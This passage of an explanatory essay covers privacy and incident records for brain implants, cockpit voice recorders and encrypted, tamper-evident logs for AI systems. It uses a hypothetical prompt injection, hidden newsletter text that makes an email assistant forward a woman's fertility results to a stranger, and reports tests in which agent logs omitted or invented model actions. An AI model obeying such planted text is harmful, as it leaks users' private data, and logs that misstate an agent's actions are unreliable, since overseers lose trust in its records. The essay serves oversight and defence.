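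Three of the participants imagined sentences while the system decoded them in real time. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. An implant with such error rates would often misreport what its user meant.

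The researchers also tested what the system could pick up when nobody had asked the user to imagine words, which matters more for privacy. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions about how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise during the task, which suggests that the system was detecting silent counting. In another test, participants were given prompts such as to think of a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. They did not publish the output, partly because they could not tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts and partly to protect the participants' mental privacy.

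A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined sentences better than chance. An implant meant to respond only to attempted speech could therefore speak a user's private thought aloud. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which greatly reduced these errors without making attempted speech harder to decode. They tested this method only on recordings.

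Researchers tested a keyword lock for implants that decode inner speech. The system produced no output unless the user first imagined the phrase "chittychittybangbang", which people rarely think by accident. One participant completed 80 trials, half with the keyword and half without, and the lock worked correctly in 79 of them (98.75 per cent).

With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 93 per cent to almost 100 per cent. A person who silently formed 200 sentences a day would experience two or three failures at the measured rate, and about 14 at the bottom of the interval. Some failures would only stop the user from speaking, while others would release a private sentence. The participant also imagined assigned sentences rather than having spontaneous thoughts. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026)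 therefore classes the lock as a candidate safeguard rather than a validated one.

The lock also doesn't limit what the implant records. The system has to keep decoding inner speech while it is locked so that it can recognise the keyword. If the log saves every decoded sound, it will contain thoughts that the lock prevented the implant from speaking. A safer design would hold only the last few seconds in temporary memory, overwrite anything older, and save those seconds to the log only when the lock opens. They would help explain an accidental unlocking.

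### A worked example: the unintended sentence

Suppose Nadia has ALS and uses an implant that decodes attempted speech. While her brother helps her with bank papers, the implant outputs the spoken words "I don't trust him." Nadia later says she was trying to say "I don't trust it" about the new hoist beside her bed. Her brother is hurt, and she asks the manufacturer to find out what happened.

An implant like those in the *Cell* study processes speech in stages, and a log could hold the data from any of them. The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, so 256 electrodes produce 7.68 million readings a second. Every 20 milliseconds, software reduces these readings to two numbers per electrode, called features, that describe nearby brain activity. That is 25,600 numbers a second, or 300 times fewer. A neural network uses the features to estimate which speech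 sounds the user is producing, and a language model turns the sounds into words.

| Layer | What the log would contain | Fault it could locate | Could it expose unspoken thought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | The voltage at every electrode | A damaged electrode, interference or an error in filtering | Yes, possibly more as decoders improve |
| Extracted features | Summaries of brain activity every 10 or 20 milliseconds | A change in Nadia's signals since calibration; possibly whether she was trying to speak | Yes, because someone could run a decoder on them later |
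| Decoded sounds | The probability of each speech sound over time | Whether the decoder detected "him" or "it" | Yes, if decoding continues when she is not trying to speak |
| Language-model correction | The possible sentences and their scores | Whether the model replaced an unusual phrase with a common one | Yes, though some candidates may be phrases she never thought |
| Spoken output | The final text or audio, with the time | A fault in the voice software | Yes, if the implant spoke a private thought, though listeners have already heard it |

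The decoded sounds are the best place to start. If they favour "it", the language model probably caused the error. Suppose the brain signals make "it" three times as likely as "him", but the model considers "I don't trust him" ten times as common as "I don't trust it". The system multiplies the two sets of odds:

(1 ÷ 3) × 10 ≈ 3.3

It therefore favours "him" by about 3.3 to 1 and speaks the wrong word. These figures are invented, but Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language models can hide weak signals and push output towards common phrases. They suggest keeping the neural evidence, the language model's contribution and the decision to speak separate, so that auditors can examine each. An auditor with a log of only the final sentence could not tell this error from a misread signal.

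If the decoded sounds favour "him", the investigator has a harder problem, because the decoder may have misread Nadia's signals or picked up a thought she did not mean to express. The features could help, because Kunz and colleagues found a difference in brain activity between trying to say a word and imagining it, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension. But brain signals drift over time, so the investigator would need reference recordings from about the same time. They would also need the exact version of the decoder, since some decoders adapt to their users.

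This part of the investigation could hurt Nadia. Evidence that the implant had leaked a private thought would show the manufacturer was at fault, but it would also suggest to her brother that she had been thinking it. If the analysis was wrong, he might believe she had a thought she never had. Nadia should therefore decide whether to allow the analysis and who sees the result. For its records, the manufacturer may need only the type of fault and the software version, not the sentence.

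The manufacturer could reasonably keep the decoded sounds and candidate sentences from the few seconds around each spoken sentence. The implant could hold features briefly in local storage and let Nadia save them when something goes wrong. She would need to save them quickly, using a control she can operate despite her paralysis. Routinely logging raw signals is harder to defend because it exposes the most and helps mainly with hardware faults. Regular checks of each electrode could find many of those faults without continuous recording.

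The implant could also show each sentence on a screen and wait for Nadia's approval before speaking. The log would then record whether she had accepted the sentence, which might settle the question without any brain data. But each check would slow her speech, and Khajehnejad and colleagues note that even short delays can disrupt a conversation. As a compromise, the implant could ask for approval only when the decoder's confidence is low. This would catch a close choice between "it" and "him" but not a mistake made with high confidence.

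If Nadia's hospital runs the implant programme, HIPAA and the FDA's device-reporting rules would apply to much of this evidence. State neural data laws matter more for headsets and other consumer products.

### Special rights or ordinary privacy law

The main argument for special neurorights is that people have less control over their brain signals than over what they write. Someone can leave a secret out of an email, but cannot choose which signals a headset detects. Colorado's legislature similarly found, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, that collecting neural data always involves some involuntary disclosure, and that people who consent may not know what they are sharing or how much.

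Raw brain signals that seem harmless in a safety archive may also reveal more as decoders improve. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues compare stored recordings to tissue samples that hospitals collected before anyone could identify donors from the tissue alone. Later techniques made identification possible, though the donors had never agreed to it. The risk of later decoding is a good reason to keep raw signals for less time than text, whose meaning is already clear.

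Critics argue that ordinary privacy law can deal with these risks. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues favour new rights but accept that the Chilean court could have interpreted existing protections for sensitive data to include brain data, much as European lawyers once did with genetic data. The court based its ruling on consent on a general statute on human research, which supports the critics' view. Stanford Law School replies that the amendment still gives information derived from the brain a constitutional status that ordinary privacy law does not.

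The definitions may also give the strongest protection to the wrong records. Kunz and colleagues could not recover a complete sentence of free thought even with electrodes inside the brain, and a consumer headset measures brain activity much less precisely, from outside the skull. Victory notes that even a browsing history can give clues to what someone is thinking, and a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband has written the thought out in full. The neural data definitions do not cover that conversation. Other privacy rules may protect it if it reveals something like a health condition or sexual orientation, but many intimate thoughts reveal nothing of that kind.

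Davis Wright Tremaine discusses regulating the relationship between company and user instead of the type of data. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" with duties of confidentiality, loyalty and care towards their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that these duties would conflict with what companies owe their shareholders. Under Balkin's proposal, a company would owe Nadia the same loyalty whether it held her brain signals or her chats, but legislators would still have to decide how long it could keep either.

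## Cockpit voice recorders

US airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. A recorder captures everything the crew says but keeps only the most recent hours, and federal law limits who may hear the recording after an accident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan drew on aviation when they sorted the causes of AI incidents. The recorder is an obvious but imperfect model for an AI log, because it has often failed to save the evidence investigators needed, and because pilots have agreed to much more monitoring than people who use a chatbot at home.

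### How the recorder works

The main microphone is usually in the panel above and between the two pilots. The recorder picks up conversation, radio calls, alarms, engine noise and the clicks of switches, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Investigators can use these sounds to work out the engine speed or when the crew lowered the landing gear.

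The recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until it loses power. Once its memory is full, it records over the oldest audio, so nobody has to delete or listen to the audio from an uneventful day. American recorders had to hold 30 minutes of audio in 1966, and most must now hold two hours.

A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and saves the last two hours of audio. If the aircraft lands safely, the recorder keeps running, so someone has to pull its circuit breaker before it records over the incident.

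### Who may listen

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It is independent of the FAA and can recommend safety rules but not make them. Its staff retrieve the cockpit audio in their own laboratory, and under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), releasing it without authorisation is grounds for disciplinary action. The FAA can obtain the audio through the NTSB, but its regulations forbid it to use the recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

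Under section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the US Code (FindLaw, 2024), the NTSB may not publish any part of a cockpit recording. It must, however, publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. If two pilots discussed a divorce and then an engine warning, the public would probably read only about the warning.

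Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code makes the recording a last resort in lawsuits. If a passenger's widow sues an airline, she starts with the published transcript. For her to get the recording, the judge must review it in private and decide that she cannot have a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to people who need it, and can admit it as evidence only under seal. She cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence in a claim for damages, a limit with much the same purpose as the privilege for hospitals' patient safety reports.

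Most other countries follow Annex 13, a set of standards from the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must keep cockpit audio from the public. They may release a recording for another purpose, such as a prosecution, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

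### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. Two days later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that nobody had stopped the voice recorder in time to save the recording. Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) quotes her saying that a maintenance team went to get the recorder, "but it was right at about the two-hour mark".

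The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), suggests that the delay was longer. The plug came off at 17:12, so someone had to pull the breaker by 19:12 to keep the audio of that moment. The surviving audio starts at 18:31, and the recorder holds at least two hours, so it must have run until 20:31 or later. The airline's manual told pilots to pull the breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they did not.

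The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Without the audio, the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides the noise was responsible. Knowing this would have helped investigators decide whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training.

Investigators did establish that the plug came off because its four bolts were missing. The metal around the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have left. Boeing's staff had opened the plug at the factory to repair rivets and closed it without the bolts. They had also failed to create the record that Boeing required for removing parts, and none of the workers on duty said they knew who had opened the plug. The missing record was arguably a greater loss than the cockpit audio and, like an AI company's change logs, would have contained nothing private.

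The aircraft's flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, also survived and held about 68 hours of data. A third recorder, of a type airlines use for routine safety monitoring, held about 32 hours. Aviation has thus kept instrument data much longer than voice recordings and used it more freely. An AI company could do the same by routinely monitoring model versions, error codes and tool names, and opening conversations only after an incident. This would miss harms that are visible only in the conversation, such as bad medical advice in a session with no technical fault.

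### From two hours to 25

The FAA advised airlines in 2003 to add the circuit breaker to their checklists. After flight 1282, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for it, and the NTSB asked the FAA to require similar procedures everywhere. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), a safety alert from July, recommends that manuals include the instruction but does not require it.

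The NTSB also wants longer recordings, so that saving the audio depends less on someone remembering to do it after an emergency. Its report lists 22 investigations since October 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten useful audio. Ten were of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. The aircraft involved may be undamaged and carry on flying, so the recorder keeps recording over earlier audio.

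Congress ordered 25-hour recorders for airliners in 2024, and the FAA extended the requirement to other new aircraft in February 2026. The table combines the FAA's rule with its August notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New airliners | Built on or after 16 May 2025 | Built after 1 January 2021, if over 27,000 kg |
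| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | Built on or after 2 February 2027 | Built after 1 January 2021, if over 27,000 kg |
| Other new, lighter aircraft | Built on or after 2 February 2029 | No 25-hour requirement |
| Existing airliners | New recorder by 16 May 2030 | No 25-hour requirement for older aircraft |

ICAO's standard matches the EU's date and weight limit but covers only commercial transport. The NTSB objected that the FAA's proposal left out existing aircraft. The final rule also leaves them out, but the 2024 law covers existing airliners directly.

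The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder for a new aircraft costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, or $69.7 million in total over 20 years. At the government's standard value of $13.7 million per life, preventing about five deaths would offset that cost. Replacing the recorders in all 23,273 existing US aircraft that carry them would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone.

### The pilots' objections

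Thirty-seven of the 114 comments the FAA received on its proposal raised privacy concerns. Several pilots' unions feared that people would release recordings without authorisation. The Teamsters union argued that employers might misunderstand what they heard, so crews would censor themselves. Such silence can be dangerous, because pilots are supposed to question each other's decisions. The Independent Pilots Association said that some countries had used recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. Other commenters noted that a longer recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

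The FAA decided that the value to investigators outweighed these concerns. It pointed to the limits on its own use of recordings and said it knew of no reports that it had misused one. But the unions were also worried about the airlines. The Air Line Pilots Association said in a statement quoted by the travel blog One Mile at a Time that the law "does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing that information".

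The FAA largely conceded this point. After an investigation the recorder goes back to its owner, and the FAA says it has no power over what the owner does with the audio. Pilots therefore have to negotiate limits with their employers. Under stricter EU rules, an airline may use the audio only to check that the recorder works or, with the prior consent of the crew members concerned, to maintain or improve safety.

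Nobody appears to have measured whether longer recordings make pilots more guarded. Crews have talked while being recorded for decades, which suggests that recording alone does not silence them. But a two-hour recorder usually erases a conversation before a manager could seek it out, so that experience may not show how crews behave with 25-hour recorders.

### Cockpit video and pictures of sound

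The NTSB has asked for cockpit cameras since 2000. Video could show which switch a pilot touched or what a screen displayed. According to *Cockpit Image Recorders* (2023), the Allied Pilots Association opposed the cameras, telling its members in August 2004 that the benefits were "vastly overrated" and that better tools existed for investigating and preventing accidents. The new 25-hour rules cover only audio.

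Congress has extended the secrecy rules for cockpit voice recordings to cockpit video. The NTSB may publish a relevant still image, but must first protect information that readily identifies anyone, including the dead. Legislators could similarly set rules for footage from camera glasses before an accident leads people to seek it.

The NTSB published an image of the sound from UPS flight 2976, which crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025. Such images show how loud each frequency is over time, which helps investigators identify engine noises and alarms. According to the NTSB's *Docket Status*, the agency discovered in 2026 that people had used image recognition and other computational methods to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from the image. The NTSB then took its public files on all investigations offline. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reported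 on 30 May that most were back but 41 were still under review.

An AI company could make the same mistake with its logs. The maker of a mood-detecting companion app might delete recordings of users' voices and keep only the measurements its software took from them, believing these harmless. To avoid the mistake, it would have to check regularly whether newer software could turn the measurements back into speech.

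### Pilots at work and users at home

Pilots know about the microphone, are paid for the work it records and have unions to negotiate for them. US rules forbid non-essential conversation during taxiing, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet, so the minutes that matter most to an investigator should contain little about a pilot's private life. In a chatbot log, the most useful evidence may be the most intimate, such as a message about suicide. Chatbot users also have less responsibility for other people's safety than airline pilots do.

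These differences weaken the case for recording users as thoroughly as pilots, but strengthen the case for giving them similar protection. If section 1154 had covered ChatGPT, Judge Corley would have had to review Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations in private before giving the families any unpublished parts. The families could have obtained whatever they needed for a fair trial, and the conversations would have stayed under seal. Instead, Corley ordered them published with some redactions.

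Sealing would also have kept ChatGPT's replies from the public. Aviation law reduces this problem by requiring the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Copying the courtroom limits without also requiring an investigator to publish the relevant parts would mainly protect the company.

Private review by a judge also works only on a small scale. A judge can listen to two hours of audio, or perhaps 25, but could not read the 20 million conversations in the copyright case.

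### Noticing the harm in time

Overwriting works if somebody notices the harm before the recorder erases the evidence. Even in aviation, people often don't notice in time. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and the NTSB learned of it 46 hours later. A 25-hour recorder might still have lost the audio. It records only while the aircraft has power, so the audio would last about 50 hours if the aircraft was on for 12 hours a day, but only about 33 if it was on for 18.

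Many AI harms take much longer to notice, so a company could not copy the 25-hour limit directly, but counting hours of use could still help. The man in the earlier example had a stroke seven weeks after a health app gave him bad advice about his tablets. If he had used the app for 10 minutes a day, it would have recorded about eight hours of use by then. He stopped using it after the stroke, so a log of his last 25 hours of use would still contain the advice when his daughter discovered the app in June.

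The same rule would suit heavy users less well. Someone who talked to a companion app for five hours a day would overwrite the whole log within five days. A person who rarely used an assistant might leave a private conversation in the log for years, so the company would also need a maximum age for log entries.

In a crash, a power failure stops the cockpit voice recorder. AI logs have no equivalent, so a company would have to choose which events should lead it to preserve a session, such as a user's complaint or a report from a hospital. More than one person should be able to preserve a session, as at Alaska Airlines after the accident, and at least one of them should be outside the team whose product may have failed.

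### Custody and an independent investigator

An airline keeps the recorder until investigators arrive, and flight 1282 shows that its staff can lose the evidence through inaction. But once the NTSB has the recorder, the airline cannot choose which minutes to hand over. With AI logs, the company under investigation controls the servers and usually runs the search. In the copyright case, the publishers are still arguing with OpenAI about what it kept and what it could have found. A law could require a company to give an investigator a sealed copy of the logs soon after an incident, or encryption could prevent either of them from opening the copy alone.

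The NTSB still needs companies' help. For example, Boeing's engineers estimated the forces on the door plug, much as an AI developer might re-run a model for an investigator. The NTSB nevertheless blamed Boeing for the accident and named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor, a finding the FAA would have found harder to make about itself.

The EU's AI Office has some comparable powers in 2026. It can order a company to preserve data and documents and demand information about an incident. But it is also the regulator, so it would have to judge its own supervision. It can also use what it collects to enforce the AI Act. The Act gives it no general duty to find and publish the cause of each serious incident.

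In the United States, the NTSB already investigates AI systems in transport, including the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its authority does not extend to a chatbot's medical advice or a companion app's failure to notice a warning sign.

An agency investigating AI incidents could not give every incident the same attention. The NTSB took more than 17 months to publish its report on flight 1282, and a single chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users. The agency would probably have to concentrate on deaths and on faults likely to affect many people. Most other users would depend on the company's investigation or on a lawsuit, so they would need a way to preserve and obtain their own logs.

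## Encrypted logs that open only under set conditions

US law limits who may listen to a cockpit recording, but anyone with the recorder and the right equipment can still play it. Encryption can prevent that. An AI company could keep a complete log of every session without being able to read it, while several other organisations hold the keys.

In this design, the company encrypts each session under a separate key and splits that key among five parties, any three of whom can open the session together. It links the encrypted sessions with hashes so that later changes are detectable, and it regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider. The parties destroy old keys on a schedule. If someone credibly reports harm, the parties exempt only the affected session's key from destruction.

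### One key per session

Encryption turns readable text into ciphertext, which is meaningless to anyone without the key. If a company encrypted a year of conversations under one key, an investigator given that key to read a single conversation could read them all.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log for a computer that an attacker might later take over. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The computer starts with a secret number shared with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each log entry, it derives a key from the secret, encrypts the entry, replaces the secret with its hash and destroys the old value. A hash is a fixed-length value computed from other data. It is practically impossible to reverse, so an attacker who seizes the computer on Friday cannot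 work out Thursday's keys.

The trusted machine still has the first secret and can derive every key from it. Whoever runs that machine, whether the AI company or a regulator, could therefore read the whole log.

### Three of five key-holders

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret so that no single person has it. Suppose the key is the number 42. The company's software picks two more numbers at random, here 5 and 3, and uses all three to define a curve:

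q(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

It gives the five holders the values of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. It then deletes the key and the curve. Any three points determine a curve of this kind. The first three holders, for example, can recover the key as follows:

(3 × 50) − (3 × 64) + 84 = 42

Two holders cannot do this, because many such curves pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so every possible key is equally likely to someone with two shares.

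The session can still be recovered if two holders lose their shares, and a thief who steals two shares cannot open it. Any three holders can also block an opening by refusing to take part. Shamir warned that requiring everyone's consent would let a single member paralyse the group.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A share is no larger than the key, which is typically 32 bytes. For a service with 100 million sessions a day, each holder would need about 288 gigabytes to store 90 days of shares, which would fit on one ordinary disk.

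In a related method, threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to compute part of the decryption, so nobody has to reassemble the master key. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) tested this in a prototype for financial transactions in which three of five regulators had to agree. Setting up the keys took about 547 milliseconds and each opening took less than 200 milliseconds on average, so most of the delay would probably come from the organisations deciding whether to agree.

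### Linking the encrypted sessions

The company calculates a hash for each new entry from the encrypted entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || c_i)

Here c_i is the encrypted entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in this "hash chain".

Schneier and Kelsey calculated the log's hash chain from ciphertext so that an auditor could check it without reading the entries. This also protects privacy after the keys are gone. If the log kept hashes of readable text, someone who suspected that a user had searched for a particular clinic could hash the exact search and look for a match.

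A long chain is slow to check because an auditor has to work through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the company supplies the neighbouring hash at each level.

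A tree of a million entries has log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 levels, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A chain would need half a million hashes on average, or about 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach measured a proof of 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a chain.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

A company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks complete.

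To prevent this, the company can send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider every few minutes. The outsider learns nothing about the conversations, but any later version of the log has to match what the outsider received. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses an outside timestamping service. Public logs and blockchains can also work. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a second log run by the same company is weaker, because auditors would still have to trust the company.

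Somebody also has to compare the hashes. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check it. Auditors should compare hashes with each other too, in case the company has shown them different versions of the log.

### Destroying keys on schedule

If the holders delete their shares after 90 days, nobody can read the ciphertext, even if it survives on old backups. This requires at least three of the five holders to delete their shares, since any three remaining shares are enough to open the session. The company must also have deleted the original key.

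*aiAuthZ* (2026), another control system for AI agents, erases encrypted content when its retention period ends but keeps the hashes and adds a record of the erasure. An auditor can therefore still check that nobody has changed the history.

When someone reports harm, the holders keep their shares for the affected session and delete the rest on schedule. Keeping a share does not let anyone read the session, so a plausible complaint with a rough date could be enough to preserve it, while opening it would require stronger evidence. With this design, a company that kept enough metadata to find a single user's sessions could preserve only those, instead of suspending deletion for most users as OpenAI had to in the copyright case.

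### The clinic letter, from recording to opening

In the earlier example, hidden text in a newsletter caused an assistant to forward a woman's fertility results to an outsider. Suppose that this happened on 2 March and that the five key-holders are the AI company, a public incident investigator, a privacy regulator, a consumer association and a university.

The assistant has to read the newsletter and the letter unencrypted to do its work. The record of the tool call identifies the letter by message number and does not contain a copy. When the session ends, the software encrypts each part of the log under a separate key. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, similarly encrypts each step of a reasoning trace separately, so that an auditor can open one step without the others.

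On 20 March a stranger quotes the woman's results to her and demands money. She complains to the company, which finds 14 sessions that month in which the assistant had access to her email. The holders keep their shares for those sessions. Other users' sessions from 2 March become unreadable on 31 May.

The investigator asks to open only the tool calls in the 14 sessions, and two other holders agree. One tool call sent a message to an address the woman does not recognise. The investigator then asks for that session's prompt, newsletter and reasoning trace, and finds the hidden instruction. To check that the company has not altered these records, the investigator hashes the encrypted entries and compares the result with the hash lodged on 2 March. The clinic's letter stays closed, though the investigator could have asked for it too if the newsletter had looked innocent.

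| Party | What it sees before the complaint | What it sees after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Everything while the session runs; then ciphertext, times, tool names and one share | The requests and the findings |
| Investigator | One share | Tool calls from 14 sessions; the prompt, newsletter and reasoning trace from one |
| Other three holders | One share each | The requests and the reasons for them |
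| Timestamping service | Hashes and entry counts | Nothing more |
| The woman | Her request and the assistant's answer | How her letter leaked |

This arrangement protects metadata the least, since the company can still see when the woman's account sent an email.

The holders could also refuse to use their shares unless the request appears in a log that outsiders can inspect. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) calls this "transparent decryption", because nobody can then open a record in secret. The published entry should not name the woman. Once the investigator decrypts the newsletter, however, the readable copy is an ordinary file, and destroying the key will not erase it.

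### Prototypes for AI agents and chatbots

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one of the most complete prototypes built for agents. The prototype records each action in eight fields, including the proposed tool call, any human approval, what the tool did and where the agent got its information. It links the records with a chain and trees, and posts a hash to a blockchain after every 100 events.

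In tests on invented workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimated that posting one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At that interval, an agent performing one action a second would have up to 100 seconds of activity not yet covered by a posted hash. Posting a hash every 10 events would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the secondary network to about $23.

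The researchers also edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding the tree exposed every edit and deletion. Only the outside hash exposed a complete alternative version of the log.

The recorder can encrypt the content of events and give an auditor the keys to selected ones, but the operator can still read the log because it has a master secret from which it can derive every key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court could demand the key to a whole batch of events. They also note that deleting the individual keys achieves nothing if the batch key survives, because anyone with it can derive them again. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key would not help if the operator kept the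 master secret. Splitting independent random keys among several holders would avoid this problem. None of the five tested configurations added an encryption layer, so a sealed log may have more overhead than the tests measured.

The recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy, so the investigator in the clinic case would have no reasoning trace to open.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, designed a system for chatbot conversations, which are harder to chain because users edit old prompts and regenerate replies. It keeps a separate chain for each branch of a conversation and combines them into one hash for the whole account, which both the user and the company sign. Neither can then easily pass off an altered conversation as the original. For 21 kilobytes of text, the system increased storage by 0.9 per cent, and its main operations took at most a few milliseconds.

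Signed logs would help in lawsuits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted complete conversations as evidence of a defective product. Xing and colleagues point out that courts in such cases still have to rely on seized devices, admissions or trust in the company's records. The signatures in their system prove what the log contained, but the system is not designed to hide the conversation from the company.

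### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, even if it is false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the coding assistant aider. In 14 runs they made it omit the model's reply from its record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

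*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify the integrity and completeness of its log without trusting the operator, but completeness can be verified only in the sense that no recorded entry has since disappeared. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this limit by comparing a case in which the agent did nothing wrong with one in which it did something wrong that nobody recorded. The signed entries and the outside hashes are identical in both cases. The clinic log could therefore prove that the assistant forwarded one letter, but not that it forwarded no others.

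Logs can also omit events without any attacker. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, left out tool calls that the model had made, because it did not record replies that it rejected. Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second log outside the agent's software, at the points where the software communicated with the model and acted on the computer. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

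A second log for an email assistant would contain a second copy of the clinic's letter. The company could encrypt both copies, or perhaps store only hashes in the second log if both logs recorded each message in exactly the same form. Protected hardware could also make the recorder harder to bypass.

Encryption cannot stop an attacker who takes control of the recording computer from deleting old entries or writing false new ones. Hashes stored elsewhere would show that entries were missing, but only another copy of the log could restore them.

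### Incidents nobody reports

A sealed log is of little use if nobody asks to open it before its key is deleted. In the blood-pressure example, the daughter found the app in June, but under a 90-day schedule the key to the 1 March conversation would have been deleted on 30 May. The company could keep keys for a year, which is easier to justify when the logs are sealed, but a successful attack on the key holders would then expose a year of conversations.

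Automated classifiers could still check each conversation before the company seals it. But engineers could not run a better classifier on the sealed conversations a month later, or search them for an attack spread across many requests. Detecting such attacks was Anthropic's reason for requiring 30-day storage.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes using homomorphic encryption, which lets an auditor run calculations on encrypted data without reading it. This could detect a known type of failure without showing the auditor the conversation, but the check may miss failures that its designers did not anticipate. The result is also encrypted, so someone with the decryption key must read it and act on it.

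### Collusion and court orders

Suppose each of the five holders has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its shares in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least three holders leak is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. In practice, one flaw could affect several holders that use the same software, and one government could pressure all the holders in its country. Choosing holders in different countries reduces the risk from government pressure but also gives foreign organisations a say in whether a domestic investigation can proceed.

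Encryption cannot prevent three holders from agreeing to open a session improperly, or a court from ordering them to open it. A court could also order them to stop destroying keys. Such an order would be less intrusive than the one OpenAI received, because the conversations would stay sealed until someone obtained permission to open them. At 200 milliseconds per session, a single system could open 20 million sessions one at a time in about 46 days, which is too fast to deter a demand for that many. Limits on bulk opening would therefore have to come from the law or the holders' rules.

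Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR is also legally unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person.

### The "Keys Under Doormats" objection

Many security researchers distrust any system that keeps spare keys for the authorities. In 2015 the heads of the FBI and the British government were calling for police to have guaranteed access, known as exceptional access, to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) argued that this would make everyone less secure. Schneier, who had helped design the secure log, was one of the paper's 15 authors.

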